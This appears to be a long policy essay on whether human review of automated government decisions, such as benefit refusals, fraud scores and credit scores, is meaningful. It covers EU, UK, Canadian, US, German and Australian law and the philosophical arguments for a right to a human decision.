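Agencies that automate decisions often rely on appeals to correct mistakes, as South Africa's Treasury did. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 10,000 people, 5% of them appeal, and 60% of those win. Appeals then correct 300 mistakes and leave 9,700. Even a tribunal that never made an error would correct only 500, so the number of people who appeal matters more than how well the tribunal works. People who wrongly received money have no reason to appeal.

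Few people may appeal even when the decision is important to them. According to Open Forum, about 800 people had formally asked for a review of their Support at Home assessments by late March 2026. If the department carried out assessments at the same pace as in 2024–25, that was roughly one request for every 100 assessments. Some of those who didn't ask were surely satisfied, but the people who most need more help may be the least able to ask for it. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) argues that relying on complaints places an undue burden on older people, particularly those who have experienced trauma or lack the confidence or support to use a formal process.

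Appeals also move work from the agency to the public. Until Robodebt, staff had to investigate a discrepancy before claiming a debt. Under the scheme, the department could send another notice at almost no cost, while the recipient had to search for old payslips and phone former employers. If each person spent five hours on this, 20,000 notices a week would have created 100,000 hours of unpaid work. An agency that does not have to do this work has little reason to avoid false accusations.

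The powers of the person who hears an appeal determine what it can achieve. In South Africa, 99% of appeals failed, according to figures that Roberts attributes to the grant's challengers. That rate is weak evidence that the first decisions were correct if the appeal body cannot consider new evidence, because it will then tend to repeat the computer's mistakes. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) describes a similar restriction in Australian aged care, where a reviewer or tribunal can only order a new assessment, and the same algorithm then produces the new result.

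Even successful appeals may help only the people who bring them. From 2017, members of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in individual cases that the department could not establish a Robodebt debt by averaging income. The department did not challenge these rulings at the tribunal's next level, which publishes its decisions, and it kept averaging other people's incomes until November 2019. Far fewer people would have paid debts they did not owe if the first successful appeals had required the department to reopen every debt calculated the same way.

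## What does the law require of the human?

An agency's legal duties often change when an official takes part in decisions made with software. Some laws restrict decisions that software makes alone, so they may not apply when an official takes a real part. Others allow automated decisions but give people a right to challenge the result. Lawmakers have also based an agency's duties on the harm a mistake could do, regulated how organisations build and staff their systems, and required people to make decisions that involve discretion.

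### Restricting decisions by software alone

In 1978 France barred its courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assess someone's behaviour. A European directive generalised the idea in 1995, as the journalist Rijo recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026). The idea is now in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since 2018.

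Article 22 covers decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a social benefit is a legal effect. Institutions could easily evade the rule if any signature counted as human involvement, so in guidelines from 2017, Europe's data protection authorities required the involvement to be more than "a token gesture" and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

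*Humans in the lead* (2026), by the law firm Shoosmiths, lists precautions that persuaded an Austrian court that the public employment service's system for scoring job seekers was not solely automated. Advisers were trained to make their own assessments, routinely examined the results, discussed them with job seekers and kept records. Job seekers could also ask for an independent review. These procedural precautions do not show how often advisers changed a score.

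The European authorities also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which applies even if nobody complains. The Dutch regulator applied this reading in a decision against Uber, whose software had blocked drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. It fined Uber €824,990,000, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, and Uber has appealed.

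The prohibition in Article 22 has exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions that EU or national law authorises. Public bodies mostly need the last exception. A parliament can let a tax office decide automatically, as Germany's has, if the law contains suitable safeguards. Article 22 mentions a right to human intervention only for contracts and consent, but the CJEU has since held that authorising laws must provide it too. A person affected by a public agency's automated decision must therefore be able to reach an official afterwards.

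### When a score is already the decision

The CJEU's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 concerned a woman who was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the bank a poor score for her. SCHUFA maintained that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could not have obtained an explanation from either of them, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA denied making the decision.

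The ruling concerned contracts and a score from another company, so it fits best where a benefits agency gets its scores from a vendor or another ministry. If the agency runs its own model, the gap in responsibility that worried the judges does not arise, because the same body calculates the score and decides. However, it would be odd if an agency could avoid Article 22 by scoring in-house while its officials followed the scores just as closely. The court also set no percentage at which reliance counts as strong.

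A second judgment, from February 2025, concerned how automated decisions must be explained. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The CJEU held that the customer was entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her the algorithm's formula would not be enough, because few people could understand it. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides what to disclose.

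A useful explanation for a benefit claimant might be "the system would not have flagged you if your reported rent had matched your landlord's". But this right to an explanation applies to automated decisions covered by Article 22. If an official was meaningfully involved in the decision, the claimant may have to rely on the ordinary duty to give reasons, and the official may not know what produced the score.

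In November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 from a prohibition into a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed. For contracts, it would no longer have mattered whether a person could have made the decision instead. The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, dropped the rewrite from its first draft, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights network EDRi.

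EU governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Two weeks earlier, Ströbele Romero (2026) had reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in the European Parliament were still far apart. The Council and Parliament must both agree before the law changes, so the existing Article 22 still applied in early December.

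### Permission with safeguards

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it on 5 February 2026. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an agency may now make a significant decision automatically if it tells people about the decision, lets them make representations, gives them access to human intervention and lets them contest the result. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026) quotes the regulator's description of the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

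Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. Many disability claims contain health data, so an agency that wanted to automate decisions on them would need either explicit consent, or both a substantial public interest and a contract or legal authority.

The Act defines a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The minister can make regulations on what counts, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the regulator, published a detailed draft test in March 2026. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should:

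- assess the decision at a point where the assessment can still affect it,
- be able to influence the outcome,
- have the discretion and authority to alter it,
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks,
- take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

Reviewers should apply these criteria every time, before the decision takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked. Designing the system or only entering the data does not count as review. The Dutch clerks who typed in students' forms would therefore fail the test, as would the Australian aged-care assessors, who meet the person but cannot change the result.

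The draft treats software that only applies a rule set by people as making no decision of its own, and gives the example of a business that accepts certain payment cards and rejects others. This could weaken the rest of the draft, because a rule that stops a benefit whenever two databases disagree looks rather similar. An agency could use the example to deny safeguards to people affected by its crudest software, even though the draft also lists refusing a benefit and issuing a penalty as significant decisions and does not count design work as human involvement. The final guidance should limit the example to rules that, like the one about cards, do not judge anyone's circumstances.

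That guidance was due in winter 2026. The Information Commission, which replaced the ICO on 30 September, still described it as forthcoming in its 13 November report on advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026). Agencies must therefore comply with a statutory test while its official interpretation is still a draft.

The police work under a parallel provision, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), which uses the same words about meaningful involvement. It covers a legal effect only if the effect is adverse, so wrongly clearing someone as harmless does not count as a significant decision. Under the ICO's general test, favourable decisions also count, such as the automatic approval of a benefit.

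The new law changes an agency's incentives. Under the old Article 22, a council could avoid the prohibition by adding a person to the process. Shoosmiths expect this incentive to disappear where no sensitive data are involved. An agency may then find it cheaper to admit that its software decides and provide the safeguards than to pay someone to review every case. That could be better than having officials who approve everything, provided people know about the safeguards and use them.

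Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that claimants lose the four safeguards when an official takes part in the decision, however much the AI influenced the result. They can still object to a public body's use of their data, and the body must then show compelling grounds for continuing, but this is a less direct way to contest a decision.

Huq argues that officials who use AI recommendations should have to ask whether the system is suitable and reliable, and that this duty should grow with their reliance on it. Huq bases this on a 1976 judgment under which officials must make reasonable inquiries before they decide. The education secretary had ordered Tameside council to go ahead with abolishing its grammar schools because he doubted that the council could select pupils in time without the teachers' help. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled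 against him partly because he had not found out whether it could.

A court will find a breach of the duty only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries it made. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this test is strict enough for AI that threatens fundamental rights. Huq replies that the existing test is adequate, since a decision may be irrational if the authority relied heavily on a system and knew nothing about its accuracy. His argument is persuasive, but it is only a proposal for how judges should apply an old case.

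### Duties that rise with the possible harm

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the federal directive also applies when an officer makes the final decision, so a department cannot avoid it by adding a reviewer. Whether the directive applies therefore does not depend on whether the officer's signature is meaningful.

Before it uses a system, the department must complete a questionnaire, publish the results and apply the safeguards for the resulting level, under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It must update the answers if the system's function or scope changes. The levels work as follows:

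| Level | Likely effects of a decision | Final decision | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or no impact, reversible and brief | Software may make it | Not required |
| 2 | Moderate, likely reversible and short-term | Software may make it | Required |
| 3 | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | A person must make it | Required |
| 4 | Very high, irreversible and lasting | A person must make it | Required |

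The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* converts the answers into a percentage, and each level covers roughly a quarter of the scale. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for measures such as consultation, data quality and procedural fairness may also deduct 15% from its impact score.

Suppose a system scores 58%, which puts it at level 3. The deduction lowers the score to about 49%, which is level 2, and the department no longer needs a person to make the final decision. The department can therefore use precautions in place of a human decision-maker. That is defensible if the precautions prevent more mistakes than a hurried reviewer would, but the department gets credit on the questionnaire for having them, and the questionnaire does not measure how many mistakes they prevent.

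US federal agencies follow simpler rules, set out in Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. AI counts as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and train the staff who operate it. It must also arrange suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, a timely human review for people who want to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, though their chief AI officers may grant written waivers.

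The memorandum applies whether or not a person oversees the decision, and it does not require a person to make it. But "principal basis" is open to interpretation, much like "draws strongly" in the SCHUFA ruling. An agency could describe a score as one factor among several even if officials nearly always follow it. The memorandum also binds only federal bodies, so it would not cover a system like MiDAS, which was used by Michigan's state unemployment agency.

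### Duties on design and staffing

The EU's AI Act regulates the conditions in which people supervise a system. The uses it lists as high-risk include assessing eligibility for essential public benefits and granting, reducing, stopping or reclaiming them. The list also includes many uses in policing, migration and the courts. Software that only carries out rules written by people is not AI under the Act, so a scheme that averaged incomes as Robodebt did would probably not be covered.

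Article 14 requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the agency to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. According to DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), this draws attention to the agency's own workplace as well as to the product. Public bodies must also describe their oversight arrangements in an assessment of how the system may affect fundamental rights.

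This division of duties is sensible because a developer can supply a button that rejects a recommendation but cannot give an official time to use it. But the Act doesn't set a maximum caseload, and it is unclear whether "necessary support" includes enough time for each file.

The Act is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule does not cover an airport gate that only compares a traveller with their own passport.

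How much a second reviewer helps depends on how independent the two reviewers are. If each would wrongly confirm one false match in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only one in 100. If both trust the same high similarity score, they may make nearly the same mistakes, and the second reviewer adds little. The Act requires separate verification, which guards against one reviewer copying the other but can't prevent both from habitually trusting the software.

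The two-person rule also has a large exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law may lift it if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. These are the areas where public bodies are most likely to use such software.

None of these duties applied to high-risk systems in December 2026. They were due to begin in August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including benefits and biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission had wanted the start to depend on the availability of technical standards, but Parliament insisted on fixed dates. An agency that buys a system now would still be wise to obtain the controls it will need a year later.

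### Reserving discretion for people

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue a decision entirely by machine only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion means a choice between lawful results, such as whether to close a street for a festival. A margin of assessment means latitude in judging whether a condition is met, such as whether a candidate is suitable for a post. Charging a fixed annual tax on a dog involves neither, so software may do it if a legal provision permits.

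This is compatible with Berman's view that predictive models suit decisions with broad discretion better than decisions under tight rules, though the two may seem opposed. Under tight rules, software can apply the rule without predicting anything. Where officials have discretion, a prediction may inform them, but section 35a leaves the choice to a person.

Discretion in the law protects against full automation only as long as the legislature keeps it. Parliament could remove this protection by, for example, replacing a caseworker's judgement about an older person's needs with a points formula.

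Section 35a also does not cover social benefits, which fall under a separate code. That code allows full automation on much the same terms as the tax code and does not mention discretion. Under both laws, an authority that uses automation must still consider relevant facts that people report about their own case if the automatic process would miss them.

Australia has not yet settled on a general approach. Its social security law lets the department use computer programs to make decisions and treats the results as decisions of the department's head. Without such a provision, a court may find that no decision was made. In 2018 a majority of the Federal Court held that a letter generated from a tax office template, which appeared to waive interest on a man's tax debt, was not a decision because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding. The man therefore could not hold the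 tax office to the letter.

The government moved in 2026 to regulate automated decisions, with the Attorney-General leading the work, as iTnews reported in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. A narrower duty, which begins on 10 December 2026, requires federal agencies and many companies to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their software makes or substantially helps to make. People will be able to learn that such systems exist, but they will not gain a right to a human decision under this duty.

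### An official who approves 150 recommendations a day

Suppose a machine-learning model scores benefit claimants for fraud, and the software recommends stopping payments to those who score above a threshold. No payment stops until an official approves the recommendation, and she is allowed to open the file and refuse. She approves 150 recommendations a day. If she spends seven and a half hours on these cases without a break, she has three minutes for each.

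| Rule | Does her approval count as human involvement? | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only if she really assesses the cases | Whether the SCHUFA test applies inside one agency |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Only in the cases she actually considers | How the final guidance and the courts will read the test |
| Canada's directive | Yes in form, but the directive applies anyway | Whether approving a recommendation amounts to making the decision |
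| US memorandum M-25-21 | Yes in form, but the memorandum applies anyway | Whether three minutes is "suitable" oversight |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes in form, but the Act applies anyway | Whether "necessary support" includes time |
| Germany, section 35a | Yes, because the decision is not fully automated | Whether a mere signature is enough |

Under Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, the number of recommendations an official approves does not determine whether her review is meaningful. If she received 150 recommendations and approved them all, and has rejected none for months, a regulator would have good reason to suspect a token gesture. A good model could also explain the lack of rejections, so the agency would need other evidence that she examines the files. If she approved the same number but received 200 and rejected 50, she had even less time for each, but the rejections suggest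 that she influenced the results.

British regulators have seen this problem in recruitment. Employers told the ICO that hiring managers reviewed the scores and chose candidates themselves. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* found that employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications. Managers often ignored low-scoring candidates or just confirmed their scores. An official with 150 fraud cases might likewise study the borderline ones and confirm the highest scores with little scrutiny.

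Because the British draft applies its test to each decision, if she reads 30 files properly in a day and signs the other 120 unread, only those 120 are solely automated. The agency probably can't tell which they are, so the safest course is to offer all 150 people the safeguards.

The consequences of failing the test also differ. In the EU, the 120 decisions would be unlawful unless a law authorised the agency to automate them. In Britain they could be lawful if the agency supplied the safeguards and used no sensitive data, so a British agency would risk less by admitting that nobody read the files.

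In Canada, the requirement depends on the impact level. At level 2, the department could lawfully remove the official altogether. At level 3 or 4, a person must make the final decision, and the official's signature satisfies the literal wording. That requirement has little point if she may approve whatever appears on the screen, but the directive sets no minimum review time or rate of disagreement to distinguish deciding from automatic approval.

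Germany's section 35a would probably not apply, because a person took part, so the decision was not fully automatic, and a benefit case would come under the social code anyway. An older rule in German law may help the claimant more. If the law gives an official discretion over whether to withdraw a benefit, she must exercise it, and a court can annul her decision if she did not. As evidence that she did not, the claimant could point to a letter that repeats the software's grounds without mentioning his own circumstances.

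A British claimant might use Huq's argument similarly. If the agency has never measured how many of its fraud recommendations are wrong, it has arguably failed to make reasonable inquiries, even if the official spent an hour on the claimant's file.

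## Is a human decision owed to people even if the machine is more accurate?

Laws that promise people a human decision rarely explain why they should have one. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, observed that no jurisdiction had defined the right precisely. If its only purpose were to prevent mistakes, it would be pointless where software makes fewer of them than people do. The bail algorithm in the mid-Atlantic city made fewer than most judges. Philosophers and lawyers have therefore looked for reasons that hold even when the software is more accurate. The best developed is that public power needs to be legitimate.

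### Danaher's argument from legitimacy

A tax office can take people's money whether or not they agree, so good results may not be enough to entitle it to do so. A decision-making process is legitimate, in Danaher's sense, if it has what it needs to exercise this kind of authority rightfully. His argument has three steps:

1. A legitimate process for making public decisions must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
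2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems leaves less room for people to do either.
3. This reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Someone who judged procedures only by their results would reject step 1. Danaher replies that such a person might have to accept cruelty to witnesses if it produced more accurate verdicts. But he also thinks results matter, because a respectful process can still lead to terrible decisions. He therefore counts a loss of understanding against a system without automatically ruling the system out.

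Danaher illustrates step 2 with Amazon's warehouses, where software assigns goods to any free shelf space and workers need its directions to find anything. The workers know what the system is for but could not follow how it works. He fears that public agencies will gradually reach the same point by adopting software because it performs well and then letting it grow more complex.

Danaher argues that treating people as moral equals means letting them examine and criticise the factors a program relies on, though not every technical detail. On this view, it isn't enough for citizens to know that a program looks for likely tax evaders. Secrecy laws often prevent such scrutiny, as do the difficulty of interpreting learned models and the fact that most programs depend on many others.

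Danaher models his argument on the political philosopher David Estlund's case against *epistocracy*, or rule by those who know best. Suppose political questions have better and worse answers, and some people are better at finding them. If power is legitimate because it produces good results, those people should apparently be in charge. Estlund rejects this conclusion because a government must justify its power with reasons that the people under it can understand and accept. Danaher replaces the experts with software, which is in one way more worrying because citizens can at least ask an expert for her reasons. He notes, however, that experts too may be unable to explain everything they know.

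### Why he doubts the remedies

Danaher thinks these systems would be difficult to dismantle, because the technology that feeds them is everywhere and easy to overlook. Dismantling them might also be wrong, because an understaffed tax agency can use algorithms to find evasion that its employees would miss, and if Zarsky is right about prejudice, algorithms would also make some decisions fairer.

The alternative is to keep the systems and find a way for people to stay involved. Danaher sees two problems with human review. If nobody can interpret the system, the reviewer has little to assess. If experts can interpret it, citizens and judges will depend on them for an explanation they will rarely feel able to challenge, so power will pass from the software to the experts.

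He also considers helping citizens directly. Drugs or implants that sharpened people's reasoning would not let them follow a model trained on billions of records. Filming officials would give people more data but no better understanding of it. Personal AI assistants sounded more speculative when he wrote in 2016, but a claimant can now ask a language model to explain a refusal letter. His objections to them still have some force, because the claimant would depend on the company that built the assistant, the agency would still hold far more data, and following good advice is different from understanding a decision. Danaher concludes that the most viable solution is a legal right to review combined with some way of improving people's understanding, but he is not optimistic about it.

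His objection to experts goes a little too far. Many claimants already need an adviser to explain the benefit rules, and this doesn't make their appeals illegitimate. But they can choose an adviser who is independent of the agency, and few independent advisers can yet analyse a fraud model. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* similarly argues that publishing information about a system, or telling people what would have changed their result, can leave them dependent on others. It proposes explanations designed to help the public scrutinise power.

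### Is opacity itself the problem?

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations owed to the public. This seems right. If a program that nobody understands decides which office handles a file, and every office would treat it the same way, the claimant has lost nothing that matters. Robodebt's averaging, by contrast, was simple enough to explain in a sentence, but it wronged people because the debts had no legal basis.

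Volkov then argues that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be bound by these obligations in the relevant sense. The usual standards of legitimacy therefore apply to them with less force, and critics need a new basis for calling them illegitimate. This argument matters more for an imagined state run by software than for a benefits office. A department that delegates work to a fraud model still has a duty to explain its decisions, even though the model has no such duty.

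Another reply to Danaher compares software with real voters and officials instead of ideal ones. Most voters never study how agencies make decisions, which is reasonable, because learning takes effort and one vote rarely changes anything. They would understand little about benefit decisions even without an algorithm. Officials may not understand their own decisions very well either. A 2010 review of sentencing research by Goodman-Delahunty and Sporer found that the reasons judges gave did not reliably indicate what had influenced them. If we accept rulings from an experienced judge who cannot fully explain her intuition, it is hard to object to opaque advice that makes her more accurate.

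The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg argues that public agencies require officials to give reasons precisely because people are inscrutable and prone to bias. If a judge writes that she detained a man because he had no fixed address, he can produce a lease, whatever her real motive was. He can't do the same with an opaque score, because it doesn't include a reason he could disprove.

Voters' ignorance is also a poor excuse for an agency whose decisions mainly affect a minority. Most people will never claim a disability benefit and have little reason to learn how the software assesses claims. Those who do claim it have a strong reason to learn, but often lack the time or money to do so. An agency cannot call its system understandable just because someone with a statistics degree could follow it.

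Danaher's argument is therefore convincing against criteria that the people affected cannot examine or dispute, but much weaker as a case for having an official make every decision. A published rule that software applies automatically may meet his requirements better than an official who follows a score she doesn't understand.

### Justice in the individual case

A second reason for a human decision is that rules and models necessarily generalise. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) describes individual justice as the idea that people deserve to have their own case assessed on its merits. This differs from individual fairness in computer science, which means giving similar people similar results. A model can be fair in that sense and still treat people with the same recorded features identically, whatever other differences there are between them.

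Suppose a model uses ten yes-or-no facts about each of 100,000 claimants. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, so on average about 98 people share each one and get the same score. With 20 facts there would be more combinations than claimants, and many people could have a combination that nobody else shared. But the model would still calculate their scores from what happened to other people and leave out any fact that nobody had recorded.

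Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, concludes that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice. Writing about courts, Geddes (2022) argues in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that the law has traditionally gained credibility by carefully evaluating the individual, whereas a predictive algorithm's authority comes from patterns in a population.

Critics can answer that officials generalise too. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that simple decision trees using only a few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions. If judges mostly apply a short checklist, defendants get less individual attention than the ideal suggests. However, a decision tree could predict nearly all of a judge's rulings and still miss the few that matter most here, those in which she noticed something unusual, as the stronger judges in the mid-Atlantic city seem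 to have done.

A more serious objection is that individual attention is scarce and agencies may distribute it unfairly, as Binns warns in his 2022 article. If an agency refuses 1,000 claims and its officials have time to study 100, it applies only the general rule to the other 900. The 100 may well come from people who have a lawyer or write the most persuasive letters. Individual justice can also conflict with consistency, since two officials may disagree about which hardships deserve an exception.

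A common proposal is to let algorithms handle the patterns and have people examine the problematic cases. In the summary of his seminar *Human judgements in AI loops* (2020), Binns warns that this may raise more ethical questions than it resolves. One difficulty is that somebody must first identify the problematic cases, and software may pick out only the kinds its designers foresaw.

The claim that only a person can look beyond the recorded facts is also less obvious than it was in 2022, because an AI agent could ask a claimant about whatever the records leave out. Like an official, the agent might misjudge her answer.

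### Being heard by someone who can act

Some people object to automated decisions less because of the result than because of how the process treats them. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments on how people judge algorithmic decisions. Participants were concerned about indignity as well as arbitrariness and generalisation. The style of explanation mattered mainly when participants could compare several styles, so an agency probably can't remove the objection just by rewording its letters.

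"Dignity" here covers both the complaint that software treats a person as a data point and the complaint that she has no chance to tell her side to anyone who can act on it. Human contact may answer the first complaint but not the second. Australia's aged-care assessors, for example, may be very kind to the people they meet, but they cannot change the result.

The best objection is that officials can be more humiliating than machines. The Dutch officials who gave a young woman a smaller grant because she could sew her own clothes treated her as an individual, but in a humiliating way. In an experiment by Miller and Keiser (2021), Black participants preferred a red-light camera to a police officer when a picture suggested that the local police force had too few Black officers. An impersonal process may be more respectful to someone who expects prejudice.

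Hearings also take time, and many people get none at all. *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) describes access to justice around the world as dire. A claimant with no money for food may reasonably prefer an automatic payment today to a respectful interview in three months. Few people would feel insulted by an automatic approval, so respect is mainly a reason to give hearings to people whom a decision would harm. Those hearings should come before the harm if possible.

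### The person who takes the blame

When a decision ruins someone's life, somebody should answer for it. Software cannot apologise or resign, and punishing it would achieve nothing. Requiring an official to make the decision seems to ensure that someone is always responsible.

The person held responsible for an automated decision may be the wrong one. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame for a system she had little control over, which protects the technology and the people behind it.

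One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps supplying cooling water, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they misjudged the level. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the accident began but had kept the reactor running.

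In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her properly, and the car's built-in emergency braking was disabled while the car drove itself. The safety driver, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, was looking down. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Elish accepts that people in this position may be at fault, but argues that attention focuses on them and overlooks others who may have had as much control or more.

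Formal rules can ensure in advance that blame falls on the human. Elish explains that regulators certify an aircraft's autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails to cope, the autopilot has by definition not malfunctioned, so only the pilot is left to blame. A public agency could create the same situation by instructing officials to verify every recommendation. An official would then break her instructions each time she missed a mistake, even if her managers gave her only three minutes per case.

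In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could learn that the machine had malfunctioned only from patients who felt pain. Before the accidents became public, investigators had spent months on them and traced the fault to the manufacturer. This suggests that an agency should not blame anyone until it has established what its official could see and change.

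The need for responsibility is therefore a good reason to identify the people who chose the system, set its threshold and decided how many reviewers to employ, but it doesn't show that an official must approve every case. An official should answer for ignoring a bank statement in front of her, but not for a fault in a model the agency never let her examine.

### Perceived fairness is not legitimacy

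In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) asked people to rate the fairness of four ways of making decisions in predictive policing, school admissions and matching refugees with municipalities. Each participant read about one procedure and judged it without knowing how any particular case turned out.

| Procedure | Who analyses the case | Who decides | How fair people found it |
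|---|---|---|---|
| Official alone | Official | Official | In between |
| High human involvement | Algorithm and official, every time | Official | Fairest |
| Low human involvement | Usually only the algorithm | Official | In between |
| Machine alone | Algorithm | Algorithm, with no override | Least fair |

Participants' beliefs about accuracy explained part of the difference. They also rated procedures for predictive policing lower than those in the other two areas. They did not seem to care much whether an official did all the work or the machine did most of it. An agency could therefore make a fully automated system look fairer by adding an official who seldom examines a case.

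Other studies have produced mixed results. According to Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's review, Simmons (2018) found that 600 participants viewed bail decisions no differently whether or not the judge had a computer program's help. Marcinkowski and colleagues (2020) found that students considered an algorithm fairer than a university admissions committee. Nagtegaal (2021) found that public employees preferred human decisions for complex tasks that are hard to quantify, and algorithms for simpler ones. These results count against a general rule that people want a human to decide.

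An agency has good reason to care about these opinions, since people who consider a procedure fair are more likely to comply with the law. *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* uses the term "sociological legitimacy" for citizens' acknowledgement of a government's right to rule. But citizens' opinions cannot establish that the agency is entitled to its power. *Legitimate power, illegitimate automation* criticises theorists for confusing legitimacy with public acceptance, or with fairness, accuracy or efficiency.

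Robodebt would have been unlawful even if a survey had shown that most Australians thought it fair, and a tax that everyone resents may still be legitimate.

### What kind of control does each reason support?

The four reasons call for different people to have different powers:

| Reason | What it requires | Control that could provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Criteria the people affected can understand and dispute | Published criteria, and public debate before the agency adopts the system |
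| Individual justice | Attention to relevant facts the system leaves out | An official who can gather those facts and change the result |
| Being heard | A chance to speak to someone who can act | A hearing, before any serious harm |
| Responsibility | An answer from those who could have prevented the mistake | Named managers who control the model, the threshold and the staffing |

An official's signature on an automated decision doesn't make the criteria clearer or add facts to the file. The person affected has still not spoken to anyone, and if something goes wrong, the signature mostly shows whom to blame.

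Only individual justice and being heard require an official to deal with the particular case, and neither requires it in every case. Suppose officials would wrongly decide 600 of 10,000 claims and software 400. Leaving every claim to officials would mean 200 more wrong decisions, and the people affected could fairly ask what they had gained. The agency could instead automate only the approvals, and let anyone whose claim the software would refuse speak to an official first. This should preserve much of the gain in accuracy, provided officials depart from the software because of facts it lacked, not just because they weigh the same facts differently.

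The case for a human decision is stronger when the decision condemns someone. Michigan used software to accuse people of deceiving the state, as well as to calculate overpayments. Whether someone deceived the state depends on what she knew and intended. A person facing that accusation has good reason to want another person to hear her explanation and decide whether to believe it, even if the software is right more often. Someone whose tax bill contains an arithmetic mistake mainly needs the agency to correct it.

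## How can an evaluator tell whether human control works?

Two benefit offices each review 10,000 recommendations a year to pay or refuse a claim. In each office, 500 of the recommendations are wrong and the officials override 400. An inspector who looked only at the override rate would see 4% in both and might conclude that they work equally well. In this invented example, somebody has also found out the right answer in every case:

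| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 350 | 20 |
| Right recommendations spoiled | 50 | 380 |
| Wrong recommendations left standing | 150 | 480 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 200 | 860 |

Without any review, each office would have made 500 wrong decisions. Officials in Office A reduced that number to 200, while those in Office B raised it to 860. Office B did no better than it would have by reversing 400 recommendations at random. If its managers responded by setting a target of 800 overrides, staff would probably correct 40 mistakes and reverse 760 correct recommendations, raising the number of wrong decisions to 1,220.

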